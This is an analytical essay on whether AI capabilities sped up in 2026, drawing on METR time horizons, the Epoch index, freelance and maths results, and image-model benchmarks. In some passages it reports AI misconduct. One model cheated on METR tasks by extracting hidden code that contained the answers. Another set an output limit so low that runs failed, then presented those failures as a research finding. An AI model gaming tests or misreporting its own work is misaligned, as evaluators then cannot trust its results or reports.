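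The choice of tasks matters even more. METR has published some of its tasks, and leaving those out cut the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 by 40 per cent, to just over 7 hours. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on them. The model did especially well on a handful of public optimisation tasks, and METR suspects that the drop mainly shows how much a few tasks can affect the result. The human times are also uncertain. METR's analysis suggests that 80 per cent of individual attempts fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and METR had measured times for only 5 of the 31 longest tasks.

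These errors matter much less over several years than over a few months. If horizons double every 129 days, a 40 per cent error equals about three months of progress. An error of that size barely affects a trend that began in 2023, but it could create or hide a speed-up between two models released three months apart.

The ECI supports the 129-day figure. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Naam cites a rule of thumb that five ECI points correspond to one doubling of the 80 per cent horizon. At 14 points a year, that makes 2.8 doublings a year, or one every 130 days. The two measures aren't fully independent, since both rely heavily on tasks that computers can mark. Naam also thinks such conversions greatly overstate what models can do in real work.

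### The jump at Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 and gave it only to selected organisations. METR tested an early version and estimated its 50 per cent horizon at 16 hours or more, with a 95 per cent interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. Only five of METR's 228 tasks take people 16 hours or more, and METR now warns on its chart that measurements above that level are unreliable. Metavert lists the horizons of recent models as follows, with 95 per cent intervals in brackets.

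| Model | Release | 50 per cent horizon | 80 per cent horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4.9 hours (2.7–10.4) | 49 minutes (21–105) |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 5.9 hours (3.3–13.6) | 66 minutes (32–132) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12.0 hours (5.3–60.6) | 70 minutes (27–170) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | 6.4 hours (3.9–11.6) | 90 minutes (52–159) |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 5.7 hours (3.1–12.8) | 54 minutes (24–109) |
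| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | April 2026 | 17.4 hours (8.5–55.1) | 3.1 hours (1.6–6.7) |

The jump comes at a different model in each column. At 50 per cent, Claude Opus 4.6 doubled the record in two months, and Claude Mythos Preview then raised it by less than half. At 80 per cent, Claude Opus 4.6 barely beat GPT-5.2, and Claude Mythos Preview doubled the best earlier result.

In the spring, Lee (2026) wrote in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that nobody could tell whether the apparent acceleration at Claude Opus 4.6 was real, because the model had solved some of METR's hardest tasks and few remained to show where its limit was. Commenters on the post *METR Time Horizons* noticed that the model's result looked ordinary at 80 per cent, and one thought that progress at that level had already returned to a slower pace after o3. The result for Claude Mythos Preview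 counts against a slowdown. Both horizons nearly tripled in the four months between GPT-5.2 and Claude Mythos Preview, doubling about every 11 weeks. That is faster than the trend, but the intervals are wide, and both models were record-holders, which makes the rise look steeper.

The AI critic Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, objected to the alarm over METR's chart. He argued that success half the time is a low bar, and that tasks too easy to test a model at a 50 per cent success rate can still test it at 80 per cent. He is right that the 80 per cent horizon has more room left, but Claude Mythos Preview stands out most on that measure. His better point, based on a chart by Naam, is that the model was close to the trend on the ECI.

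Epoch AI's September table has no score for Claude Mythos Preview. The nearest substitute is Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class that Anthropic released to the public in June. It scored 162.5 when the trend line was at 162.0. Even if Claude Mythos Preview had scored the same in April, it would have been only three points above the line and well inside the expected range. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro, also released in April, scored 161.7.

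Anthropic reported a larger jump on its own version of the index, which includes internal tests. In the document it published with the model, it calculated how much faster scores rose after a break in the trend. Growth went from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year with the break at Claude Opus 4.5, and from 15.7 to 67.4 with the break one model later, at Claude Opus 4.6. Moving the break by one model therefore raised the estimated speed-up from 1.9-fold to 4.3-fold. Claude Opus 4.7, which Anthropic released nine days after announcing Claude Mythos Preview, returned to the earlier trend.

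METR's next attempt to measure a time horizon failed for a different reason. In June, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same software. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. Counting such attempts as failures gives a horizon of 11.3 hours, leaving them out gives 71 hours, and counting them as successes gives more than 270 hours. METR doesn't consider any of these a robust measurement. Based partly on other test results, it believed the model was not far beyond its rivals, and the model's ECI score of 161.1 is consistent with that.

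Since then, METR has turned to other evidence. In September, METR (2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5's abilities on five tasks, including a restricted version of the competition to train a small copy of GPT-2 quickly. In METR's 20 November update on public models, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) conclude that the abilities most useful for AI research are growing quickly and becoming harder to measure. The rough estimate for Claude Mythos Preview remains the highest on METR's time-horizon chart.

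### One break, one jump or a rate that keeps rising?

A single rise in the rate of improvement in 2024 best explains the public data up to the summer of 2026. Reasoning models gained 14.8 ECI points a year between o1-mini and GPT-5, and 14.9 between GPT-5 and Claude Fable 5. If the rate had kept rising, the second figure should have been clearly higher. Starting from o1 instead of o1-mini lowers the first figure to 11.5, which looks like mild acceleration. But o1 came out only three months after o1-mini and was unusually strong for its date.

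METR's shrinking doubling times don't show that the rate kept rising, because a single increase could produce them. The periods since 2019, 2023 and 2024 all end with the same models, so each later start leaves out more of the slow years. If horizons doubled every seven months through 2023 and every three months in 2024 and 2025, the average doubling time would be 3.7 months measured from the start of 2023 and three months measured from the start of 2024. METR also found that steady exponential growth fitted its data up to March 2025 much better than a hyperbolic curve, whose growth rate keeps rising.

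A one-off jump in 2026, on top of the 2024 break, is plausible. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better successors), the blogger thezvi accepts that one could argue from public models that capabilities jumped with Claude Mythos Preview and otherwise improved at an unchanged rate. METR's 80 per cent horizons fit that account. The ECI doesn't, because its public scores stayed close to the line until June and rose well above it only in the autumn. The two measures therefore put any jump about half a year apart.

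Continuing acceleration has the least support from public models. Several of Epoch AI's steepening curves predicted the data up to April 2026 about as well as the two lines, and Claude Fable 5.2 then beat the September forecast. But the record had risen by less than a point between late April and the start of September, so part of the autumn's gain made up for a slow summer. From GPT-5.5 Pro in April to Claude Fable 5.2 in November, the slope is about 22 points a year, well above 14, but it depends on two models from different editions of the index. thezvi thinks unreleased models make the case for acceleration much stronger. Without them, it would take several more public models to distinguish a lasting rise in the rate from a single jump.

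## Does the speed-up show outside benchmarks?

In mathematics, freelance work and company revenue, AI had much larger effects in 2026 than in earlier years, and some of those effects grew at a rising rate. This evidence matters because the 2024 speed-up in the ECI and in METR's time horizon could partly come from how those measures work. But the evidence can't settle the question, because most of it begins after 2024, and useful results can arrive in a burst even when ability improves steadily.

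### Could the tests have created the speed-up?

Ability has no natural unit, so every scale depends on an assumption about which gains are equal. The ECI assumes that scores on every test follow the same S-shaped curve, with only its position and steepness varying between tests. On a test with a discrimination (steepness) of 0.2, rises from 50 to 73 per cent and from 73 to 88 per cent therefore each count as about five points. Nothing outside the tests confirms that these are equal gains in ability. Another curve might fit the scores about as well but space the models differently, although this would probably change the gaps between individual models more than the overall trend.

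The choice of tests is a bigger worry. Test designers write questions that current models find hard, and since 2024 they have concentrated on mathematics, programming and long chains of reasoning, the tasks that reasoning models do best. If a pupil's marks rise by 4 a year in writing and 20 a year in mathematics, an average that counts the two equally rises by 12 a year. If mathematics then counts three times as much as writing, the average rises by 16 a year, although the pupil is learning no faster.

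The time horizon could have a similar problem. METR's shortest tasks are single steps that take a person a few seconds, while most of the others are whole projects. Small gains in reliability matter more over many steps. Suppose a model's ability rises by one unit a year, and each unit multiplies the odds of success by 1.5 on short tasks and by 3 on long ones. In a year, success could rise from 50 to 60 per cent on a short task and from 50 to 75 per cent on a long one. A curve that assumed each unit doubled the odds on every task would record the first gain as 0.6 units and the second as 1.6. Steady progress would seem to speed up almost threefold as models moved on to the long tasks. METR's trend did steepen at about the point where models had mastered the short ones.

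If this is what happened, the two measures don't confirm each other. Both began to rely on long reasoning tasks at about the time developers began training models for those tasks.

However, a change of tests can't explain why reasoning models beat ordinary ones on the same questions. Epoch AI made this kind of comparison and found that, on some tests, the first reasoning models gained about as much as they would have from ten times the pretraining. This is good evidence of a one-off jump, but it doesn't show that later models improved at a faster rate.

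Unlike ECI points, the hours in a time horizon are a real unit, but they measure task length, and converting task length into ability requires another assumption. Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon was more than twice as long as Claude Opus 4.5's. If ability were proportional to hours, that one update would have added more ability than all previous AI progress.

Epoch AI also found a speed-up in its mathematics index, but that index too joins older, easier tests to newer, harder ones. WeirdML, the only single test among Epoch AI's four measures, showed no speed-up. This could be because the speed-up is an artefact of joining tests or, more simply, because developers hadn't trained models for WeirdML's conditions. The possible artefact doesn't negate the gains of 2024, but it is a reason to distrust exact comparisons such as 14 points a year against 6.

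### Practising what computers can check

A real speed-up on tests might still be narrow. Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, argues that models become good at what they can practise. (Goodhart's law says that a measure becomes less reliable once people target it.) Programming suits practice because the work is text and a computer can run the result. For most other jobs, the internet holds descriptions and advice but no record of anyone doing the work. Reed compares this to training AlphaZero on chess commentary instead of chess games.

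Even in programming, a solution can pass an automatic check without being good enough to use. Reed reports that people who maintain software projects would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept on SWE-bench, a test made from real programming problems.

Most work has no benchmark. Mercor's *A benchmark map of the US economy* compares 29 benchmarks with an official list of 18,797 tasks that Americans do in their jobs, and finds that the benchmarks cover 924 of them, or about 5 per cent. The benchmarks cover at least one task in 29 of 36 computing and mathematics occupations, but in only 9 of 62 education occupations. Mercor sells training data and tests, so it has an interest in finding gaps, but the imbalance is too large to dismiss.

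METR's tasks are also unusually tidy. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains that METR rated the longer tasks in its original set for "messiness", the ways in which real work is less neat than a test. The average was 3.2 out of 16 and no task scored above 8, whereas writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15. METR found similar progress on its tidier and messier tasks. This is evidence against the claim that AI has improved only on tidy tasks, but it doesn't cover the messier half of the scale.

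### Paid work

Freelance jobs are closer to that messier half. The Remote Labor Index, from the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI, consists of 240 real jobs from the freelance platform Upwork. The jobs were worth over $140,000 in total and took a person 29 hours each on average. An AI system gets the client's instructions and files, a fixed budget and up to 24 hours. Professionals then judge whether its work is as good as the freelancer's.

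Welingelichte Kringen's *Gaat AI al het thuiswerk overnemen?* (2026), an article on a Dutch news site, reports that the best system succeeded at 2.5 per cent of the jobs in October 2025, 15.8 per cent in July 2026 and 41.3 per cent in November. The odds of success, a better measure of growth for a score that can't exceed 100 per cent, grew by about 25 per cent a month up to July and 39 per cent a month afterwards. But the speed-up depends on one model, Claude Fable 5.2. Without it, the November record would have been Claude Opus 5.5's 21.3 per cent, and growth since July would have slowed to 10 per cent a month.

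The kinds of job that AI does well count against Reed's argument. Scale AI lists sound effects, logos, advertisements and reports among the best results, and no computer can easily check whether a logo is good. AI still often fails at programming jobs, and at architectural drawings and other projects in which many files have to be consistent. The index leaves out manual work, conversations with clients and projects that last for months, so 41 per cent of its jobs is much less than 41 per cent of all remote work.

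In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave six models tasks that Epoch AI's staff do, such as designing graphics and planning research, and graded the results against the requirements an employee would have to meet. In October, the two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65 per cent of the requirements on average. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the output limit so low that 22 per cent of the runs couldn't return an answer, then reported those failures as an important finding about the models it was studying.

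Hong repeated the exercise in November with newer models. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82 per cent and GPT-6.2 Astra 65 per cent, although the two score about the same on the ECI. None of the six models tested met the employee standard on any task, but two Claude models analysed a data centre at the level Epoch AI expects of a contractor. In research, the models tended to reuse existing ideas and stick with their first attempt, and they chose their own work over better work by people.

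No model passed, partly because of how Epoch AI runs the test. Hong and colleagues had removed a basic chart-making task because Claude Fable 5.1 could usually do it on the first attempt, and Epoch AI now partly automates that step. If the staff keep removing tasks that models master, no model will pass for a long time, however fast the models improve.

OpenAI has published a longer record of its researchers' use of agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives the success rates in the first two rows below. The last two rows apply METR's formula to those rates, using 2.8 and 5.7 hours as typical lengths for the two groups of tasks.

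| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of two to four hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of four to eight hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50 per cent horizon | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours |
| Implied 80 per cent horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

On these rough figures, the 50 per cent horizon doubled in about five months, not far from the 129 days on METR's tasks. The 80 per cent horizon barely moved, because success rose most on the longest tasks, which flattened the curve of success against task length. The 80 per cent figures are less certain than the 50 per cent ones, because they describe tasks much shorter than those in the data. Researchers may also give agents different work as they learn what agents can do.

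Naam reaches a similar figure from OpenAI's data. He estimates that agents succeed 80 per cent of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. The models' index scores would predict horizons 33 and 41 times as long, and he finds that the gap is growing. Some of the gap arises because METR times skilled programmers who are new to the project, while an expert who knows it can be up to ten times faster. Correcting for the full tenfold difference would still leave gaps of three- to fourfold.

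### Everyday errands

Models that prove theorems still make mistakes that few people would. ShellBench, a test by the OpenClaw Foundation and several partners, gives them personal tasks in a simulated world of emails, calendars, receipts and phishing attempts, and repeats each task three times. According to UA.News' *AI agents failed more than a third of everyday task attempts*, GPT-6 Astra came first but succeeded in all three runs on fewer than half of the tasks. In 79.5 per cent of attempts at one task, agents overlooked the need to collect a child from school. About a tenth of the attempts that produced the right result also broke a safety requirement.

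Succeeding every time is much harder than succeeding once. If an agent has a 75 per cent chance of success on each run, and the runs are independent, it has only a 42 per cent chance of succeeding three times in a row.

ShellBench is new, so it can't show whether reliability is improving faster than it used to. But it helps explain why people still supervise models whose best results far exceed their own.

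### Open problems in mathematics

The pace of progress has changed most sharply in mathematics. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and found that 32 of the top 100 had been resolved in the previous six months, during a wave of AI results. That is more than mathematicians resolved from 1992 to 2025. The previous record for a single year was four, so the recent annual rate is about 16 times the record.

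Lists of successes can mislead when nobody publishes the failures. OpenAI's agents solved 372 of about 4,000 problems that the company set them, or 9 per cent, but Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026) points out that OpenAI has not released data on which ones they failed to solve. djbinder's count largely avoids this difficulty because the unsolved problems stay on the list. It would still be biased if papers about the new solutions had pushed the solved problems up the ranking. The number is also high on a different ranking, where OpenAI's October release alone resolved 90 of the top 500 problems, according to Zvi's *New Math from OpenAI*.

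The evidence suggests that AI has not just solved famous problems that happened to suit machines. djbinder found no sign that it mainly hunts for counterexamples, which made up a fifth of AI's results among the top 300 problems and a quarter of people's over the past decade. The Riemann hypothesis, a claim about how the prime numbers are distributed, is stronger evidence. Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, proved it in November with the company's internal Claude models. In a passage in Zvi's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Yudkowsky argues that this result differs from earlier ones because people had named the problem in advance as the warning sign for dangerously advanced AI.

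These results leave little doubt that AI became extremely good at mathematics in 2026, but steady improvement could also have produced such a burst. Suppose the difficulty of 100 open problems follows a bell curve, and a model's ability starts three standard deviations below the average and rises in equal steps of one standard deviation. The model can solve none at first, then 2, then 16, then 50.

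A backlog of problems had also built up. OpenAI's agents needed, on average, the equivalent of only about three hours of reasoning by its public models per solution, and most solutions came from a single prompt. Many of these problems must therefore have been solvable as soon as somebody tried a good enough model on them. Once the backlog is gone, the yearly count could fall even if models keep improving at the same rate or faster.

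### Revenue, researchers and the price of chips

In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Benjamin Todd compared four kinds of evidence in the spring of 2026, shortly after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. On Anthropic's own capability index, the model represented about six months of progress in two months. Todd used that index to estimate the model's 80 per cent time horizon at around six hours, and called the real figure a key thing to watch. The measured figure was 3.1 hours, which was still a large jump, and its margin of error includes Todd's estimate.

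Todd considered four explanations. The result could be a fluke, or Anthropic could have made an unusually large increase in training compute, as the model's fivefold higher price suggested. Models could be learning general skills that carry over from tasks that take weeks to tasks that take months. Or AI could have made Anthropic's researchers much more productive. He found the first two most plausible.

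Revenue is his favourite "benchmark", because customers pay real money and cheap rivals hold prices down. The combined revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026, so it accelerated even on a logarithmic scale.

However, combined revenue can accelerate even when neither company's growth does. OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold. Suppose one company starts with 90 per cent of the revenue and grows 3.5-fold a year, while the other grows tenfold. Their combined revenue grows 4.2-fold in the first year, 5.1-fold in the second and 6.6-fold in the third, because the faster company makes up more of the total each year. Todd therefore wanted to see whether Anthropic could keep up its pace once it had no more customers to take from OpenAI. In the first three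 months of 2026 its revenue tripled, a rate of 81-fold a year. He thought it couldn't sustain that rate because there wasn't enough compute to buy.

The evidence that AI was speeding up researchers was weaker. Anthropic staff estimated that Claude Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive, up from a median estimate of two times with Claude Opus 4.6 in February. Todd distrusts such answers because a METR study found that programmers greatly overestimated how much AI was helping them. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, estimated the true figure at around 1.6 times. Because research also needs compute, Todd reckons this would make AI progress as a whole only about 1.2 times as fast, far too little to explain the jump.

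His last indicator is the price of renting chips. If AI workers become more valuable and chips stay scarce, companies should bid up the rent towards the value of the work the chips can do. Rents had been falling by about 30 per cent a year, but over four months they rose by 30 per cent, to nearly 50 per cent above the old trend. An acceleration in what AI can do would explain this rise, but so would a shortage of chips or a rush of customers to a popular coding product, the last of which Todd mentions himself. He concluded that an acceleration driven by Anthropic might have begun, but that it was too early to tell.

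### How ability can speed up while its effects lag

Hong and colleagues suggest that economic effects lag because somebody still has to fix work that meets 65 per cent of the requirements. For example, if a job takes a person an hour and checking an AI's attempt takes 15 minutes, the job takes 75 minutes when the attempt is no good and the person has to start again from scratch.

| Chance that the AI's attempt is acceptable | Average time the person spends |
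|---|---|
| 5% | 72 minutes |
| 20% | 63 minutes |
| 50% | 45 minutes |
| 80% | 27 minutes |
| 95% | 18 minutes |
| So reliable that nobody checks | 0 minutes |

Going from 5 to 20 per cent is a big improvement in the model, but people still wouldn't have reason to use it, because the job is quicker without it. The last step saves 18 minutes, as much as going from 50 to 80 per cent. Rapid progress can therefore go unnoticed for years before modest progress changes how people work.

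Even a reliable tool speeds up only the part of the job that it does, and AI can be much better at some parts than others. TechRadar reports that OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79 per cent of tasks involving monitoring training runs, but at only 25 per cent of those involving writing software to run finished models.

Suppose writing code takes 40 per cent of the time it takes to release a new version of a program, and testing, design and deciding what to build take the rest. If AI makes the writing three times faster, the total time falls to 73 per cent of what it was, which allows 36 per cent more releases. Even a model that wrote code instantly would raise releases by only 67 per cent. Further speed-ups in coding would therefore add little to output until AI also sped up testing and design.

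## Are image models improving at a rising rate?

Image models have improved greatly since 2012, but the evidence that their progress is accelerating is much weaker than for language models. Recognition, or naming what a photograph shows, improved fastest up to 2015 and then reached the limits of what its main test could measure. The longest comparable record for generation, or producing a new picture, covers only about four years, and its largest gain came in 2023.

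### Recognising pictures

The best-known record of progress in recognition comes from ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs. In a yearly competition, programs sorted photographs into 1,000 categories, many of them breeds of dog. A program made an error if all five of its guesses for a photograph were wrong. In 2012, a neural network called AlexNet had an error rate of 16.4 per cent, compared with 26.2 per cent for its nearest rival. Most of the field soon switched to neural networks.

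Over the next five years the winning error rate fell to 11.7, 6.7, 3.6, 3.0 and 2.3 per cent. The winners of 2013, 2014 and 2015 removed 29, 43 and 46 per cent of the remaining errors, but those of 2016 and 2017 removed only 17 and 23 per cent. Progress therefore sped up and then slowed down. The slowdown was probably due more to the test than to the research. A researcher who tried the task got about 5 per cent wrong, and some of ImageNet's labels are mistaken or arbitrary, since a photograph can show several things. The organisers ended the competition after 2017.

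Measuring the compute needed to reach a fixed accuracy avoids this ceiling. Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, found that by 2019 developers could match AlexNet's accuracy with 44 times less training compute, which means the compute needed had halved every 16 months. Moore's law would have made the training run 11 times cheaper over the same period. Part of the saving came from AlexNet's long training, and the figure would have been 30 times if its developers had stopped after 62 passes through the photographs. The improvement was regular, which suggests steady exponential progress.

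Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, fitted a scaling law to many ImageNet models and estimated that better algorithms halved the compute needed to reach a given level of performance every nine months. They divided the credit for progress using Shapley values, which average each factor's contribution over every order in which the factors could be added, and found that algorithms and compute contributed about equally. The new algorithms mostly saved compute and did little to improve the use of data.

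The change from 16 months to nine is not evidence of acceleration. Hernandez and Brown tracked one old target, while Erdil and Besiroglu modelled a range of accuracies, and their 95 per cent interval of 4 to 25 months includes 16. Nobody seems to have extended either series to 2026 models.

Much recognition now happens inside language models that accept pictures, and recent tests show it is still unreliable on details. *GenOlympiad* (Hu, Bell and Zheng, 2026) used Gemini 2.5 Flash to check generated pictures. On 117 hard questions, such as how many dice a picture contained, its direct answers agreed with people's 68 per cent of the time. Agreement rose to 91 per cent when the system first marked the relevant objects. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73 per cent of the wrong answers in Google's *Humanity's First Exam* (2026), whose questions are easy for people. Both tests are too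 new to show a trend.

### From noise to a picture

The first networks to produce convincing photographs were generative adversarial networks, which date from 2014. One network turns random numbers into a picture, and another tries to distinguish its pictures from real ones. The two train against each other, so the pictures improve as the second network gets better at detecting them. *Image Generation Models* (2026) describes how, from around 2018, researchers got much better results by starting with pictures of 4 by 4 pixels and enlarging both the pictures and the networks during training. But the two networks were hard to keep balanced. According to *Vision-centric generative AI models* (2026), diffusion models were more stable to train and soon overtook adversarial networks in quality and variety.

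In diffusion training, a program mixes each picture with random noise:

x = √a · p + √(1 − a) · n

Here p is the original brightness of a pixel, n is the noise, and a falls from 1 (a clean picture) to 0 (pure static). The network receives the mixture x and estimates n. Suppose p is 0.8, n is −0.5 and a is 0.36. The mixture is then 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.8 × (−0.5), or 0.08. If the network estimates the noise at −0.4, rearranging the formula gives (0.08 + 0.32) ÷ 0.6, or about 0.67, as the estimate of p.

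To generate a new picture, the program mixes that estimate with a little less noise than before, for example with a = 0.64, which gives about 0.29, and runs the network again. Small steps help because a very noisy picture could have come from many originals, and the best single estimate is a blurred average of them. Each step rules out some possibilities, so the next estimate can be sharper. A picture usually takes tens to hundreds of runs of the network.

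To make the picture follow a prompt, the program can estimate the noise with the prompt and without it, then exaggerate the difference. If the estimates are −0.4 and −0.3 respectively, and the strength is 5, the program uses −0.3 + 5 × (−0.1) = −0.8.

Text-to-image systems became practical after OpenAI released CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with captions, in 2021. The first DALL·E, from the same year, generated a picture token by token, much as a language model generates text. DALL·E 2 and Stable Diffusion, which brought such systems to the public in 2022, used diffusion.

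In 2025 developers began to build image generation into their main language models. Google's Nano Banana Pro is based on Gemini 3 Pro, according to *Nano Banana 2 Ups Performance/Price*. In the older design, a separate network turns the prompt into numbers that steer the diffusion model. *仅次于OpenAI！智象未来图像生成模型评分位列全球第二* (2026), from the Chinese technology site 快科技, describes a newer design by HiDream in which a single transformer handles words and pixels together. OpenAI's GPT Image 2 works out the layout and the wording of any text before it draws, according to Duke University's *A New Top Banana* (2026).

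Such planning can matter more than the drawing. Hu and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol, a language model, rewrite their prompts before GPT Image 2.5 drew them. With the same image model, the share of prompts that the pictures fully satisfied rose from 14.9 to 33.0 per cent. On prompts that required a calculation, such as drawing 23 dice that add up to 131, it rose from 6.5 to 55.8 per cent, but on spatial prompts it fell from 18.4 to 12.5 per cent. Some of the recent progress in image models may therefore come from better language models, in which case it isn't independent evidence of a speed-up.

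Video models extend diffusion to a whole clip, removing noise from many frames together so that a face or a room stays the same. OpenAI's Sora, announced in February 2024, could make clips up to a minute long, and Google's Veo 3 added matching sound in 2025. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026), the log of a site where the public votes on AI outputs, records about a dozen new video models between late May and the end of September 2026. The log gives no scores for them, and the number of releases shows only how active the field is.

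### Scoring pictures automatically

For years, researchers judged image generators by the Fréchet inception distance (FID). A recognition network called Inception turns each picture into a list of 2,048 numbers, or features, and the FID compares the features of generated pictures with those of real ones. For a single feature, the formula is:

FID = (m₁ − m₂)² + (s₁ − s₂)²

Here m₁ and m₂ are the averages for real and generated pictures, and s₁ and s₂ are the standard deviations. A lower FID is better. If the real pictures have an average of 5 and a standard deviation of 2, and the generated ones have 4 and 1.5, the FID is 1.25. The full version also compares how the features vary together.

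The FID is no longer useful for judging the best image models. Yang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Representation Fréchet Loss for Visual Generation*, report that one set of real ImageNet photographs scores 1.68 against another. Their own generator got a better (lower) score of 0.72, yet people can still tell such pictures from photographs. When they averaged the results from six recognition networks and set real photographs at 1, their best generator scored 1.89, worse than the photographs.

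The FID can also move in the wrong direction. In *Rethinking FID Through the Geometry of the Reference Dataset*, Lee and Pak (2026) found that using more computation per picture made the pictures visibly sharper but worsened their FID on COCO, a standard collection of photographs. *When Are Two Scores Better Than One?* (2026) cites earlier work in which the FID underrated diffusion models' pictures of faces. A falling FID can't show a speed-up now, though it might have done so among early generators trained on the same photographs.

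Prompt-following tests check whether a picture contains what the user requested. GenEval, from 2023, has 553 simple prompts about objects, colours, positions and numbers up to four. In *GenEval 2*, Kamath, Chang and colleagues (2025) had people rescore the pictures that eight models made from those prompts. The table uses four of those models, with rates calculated from their release dates.

| Model | Release | Correct | Points gained per year | Growth in odds per year |
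|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | December 2022 | 42.5% | – | – |
| Stable Diffusion XL | July 2023 | 56.6% | 24 | 2.6-fold |
| Stable Diffusion 3 Medium | June 2024 | 75.2% | 20 | 2.5-fold |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | August 2025 | 93.1% | 15 | 3.6-fold |

Progress slowed when measured in percentage points but sped up a little when measured by the odds of success. Near 100 per cent, however, a few disputed pictures can change the odds greatly, and the sample leaves out strong models such as DALL·E 3. With more detailed prompts, four of the eight models scored about 95 per cent or higher, so GenEval can't measure much further progress.

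Its automatic marker also relied on outdated recognition networks, so it gave Gemini 2.5 Flash Image 75.4 per cent, almost 18 points too low. In *EPIC* (2026), GPT-5.5 reviewed 227 pictures that the marker had failed and judged 84 per cent of them correct. Marking errors therefore explain part of the apparent slowdown in the automatic scores.

GenOlympiad, with 801 much harder prompts, leaves more room for improvement. The top score jumped to 23.9 per cent with Nano Banana Pro in November 2025, and none of the image models tested from the next ten months has beaten it. OpenAI's successive image models, released between April 2025 and September 2026, scored 5.2, 6.0, 10.2 and 14.9 per cent. Their gains grew from 0.8 points in the first eight months to 8.9 in the next nine, but they were still catching up with Nano Banana Pro.

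Image models can improve in some ways while getting worse in others. *When Pretty Isn't Useful* (2026) found that newer models follow prompts more closely, but that their pictures are worse than older models' for training recognition networks.

### What the votes show

Preference rankings avoid automatic markers. People see two pictures made from the same prompt, without knowing which model made which, and choose one. A statistical model then gives each image model a score, such that the chance of a win depends on the lead d:

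P = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

A lead of 100 points means winning 64 per cent of the time. These scores have no fixed maximum, and equal gains multiply the odds of winning by equal factors, so in principle they can show acceleration. To deal with changing opponents, Artificial Analysis calculates scores from all the votes at once and fixes FLUX.2 [dev] at 1000, according to its *Image Generation Benchmarking Methodology*.

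In late September 2026, Artificial Analysis' *Text to Image Leaderboard* listed 165 models, some from 2022. The table shows the best model released by each date.

| Date | Best model so far | Score | Gain | Chance of beating the previous row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2022 | Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 548 | – | – |
| December 2023 | Midjourney v6 | 874 | 326 | 87% |
| December 2024 | Imagen 3 (v002) | 915 | 41 | 56% |
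| December 2025 | GPT Image 1.5 | 1105 | 190 | 75% |
| September 2026 | GPT Image 2.5 Sunburst | 1195 | 90 in nine months | 63% |

The best score rose by 184 points a year in the two years to December 2024 and by 160 a year after that. Progress sped up in 2025, but only in comparison with a very slow 2024, and it slowed to 120 points a year in 2026. A chart starting in December 2023 would show a strong acceleration, from 41 points a year in 2024 to 160 afterwards. The margins of error, about 10 points either way, are too small to change this pattern.

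Models missing from the table could change the result. Artificial Analysis removes models that it no longer maintains, and none of Midjourney's models from 2022 is on the list. If one of them was better than Stable Diffusion 2.1, the table exaggerates the gain in 2023. Google's Nano Banana 2.1, which Arena added to its own rankings in October, came too late for the table.

Artificial Analysis also replaces some of its prompts every month and drops those that no longer separate strong models from weak ones. This keeps the ranking useful to buyers but makes rankings from different months hard to compare. In June, HiDream-O1-Image-1.5 was tied with GPT Image 1.5 for second place, 74 points behind GPT Image 2. By September, after a revision of the benchmark, HiDream-O1-Image-1.5 was 28th, 151 points behind.

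Rival rankings differ too. Microsoft's MAI-Image-2.6 beat its predecessor by 79 points on Arena but by only 45 on Artificial Analysis, according to Microsoft AI's *MAI-Image-2.6 launches at No. 2 on Arena* (2026). Scores can also fall after a launch. OpenAI's leading model had 1264 points in mid-December, based on about 9,000 votes, but 1243 by 9 January, based on 30,000, according to *Text-to-Image Arena* (2025) from LMArena, as Arena was then known. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) found that a few favoured companies could privately test many versions of a model for the site's text rankings and publish only the best, which rewards luck as well as quality.

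Votes also become less informative as pictures improve, because voters choose by taste when both pictures meet the request. In *Best AI Image Models 2026* (Rebules, 2026), thirteen professionals at Everypixel, which sells image generation, ranked GPT Image 2 above photographs overall, but it had no statistically clear advantage over them in direct comparisons. Smaller gains in 2026 might therefore mean that there is less improvement left for voters to notice.

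Among the top image models, price has fallen faster than quality has risen. GPT Image 1.5 cost $133 per thousand pictures and scored 1105. Meta's Muse Image, released seven months later, cost $10 and scored 1112. A chart of record scores would miss this large improvement. The price drop doesn't prove a thirteenfold gain in efficiency, though, because Meta may have set a low price to attract customers.

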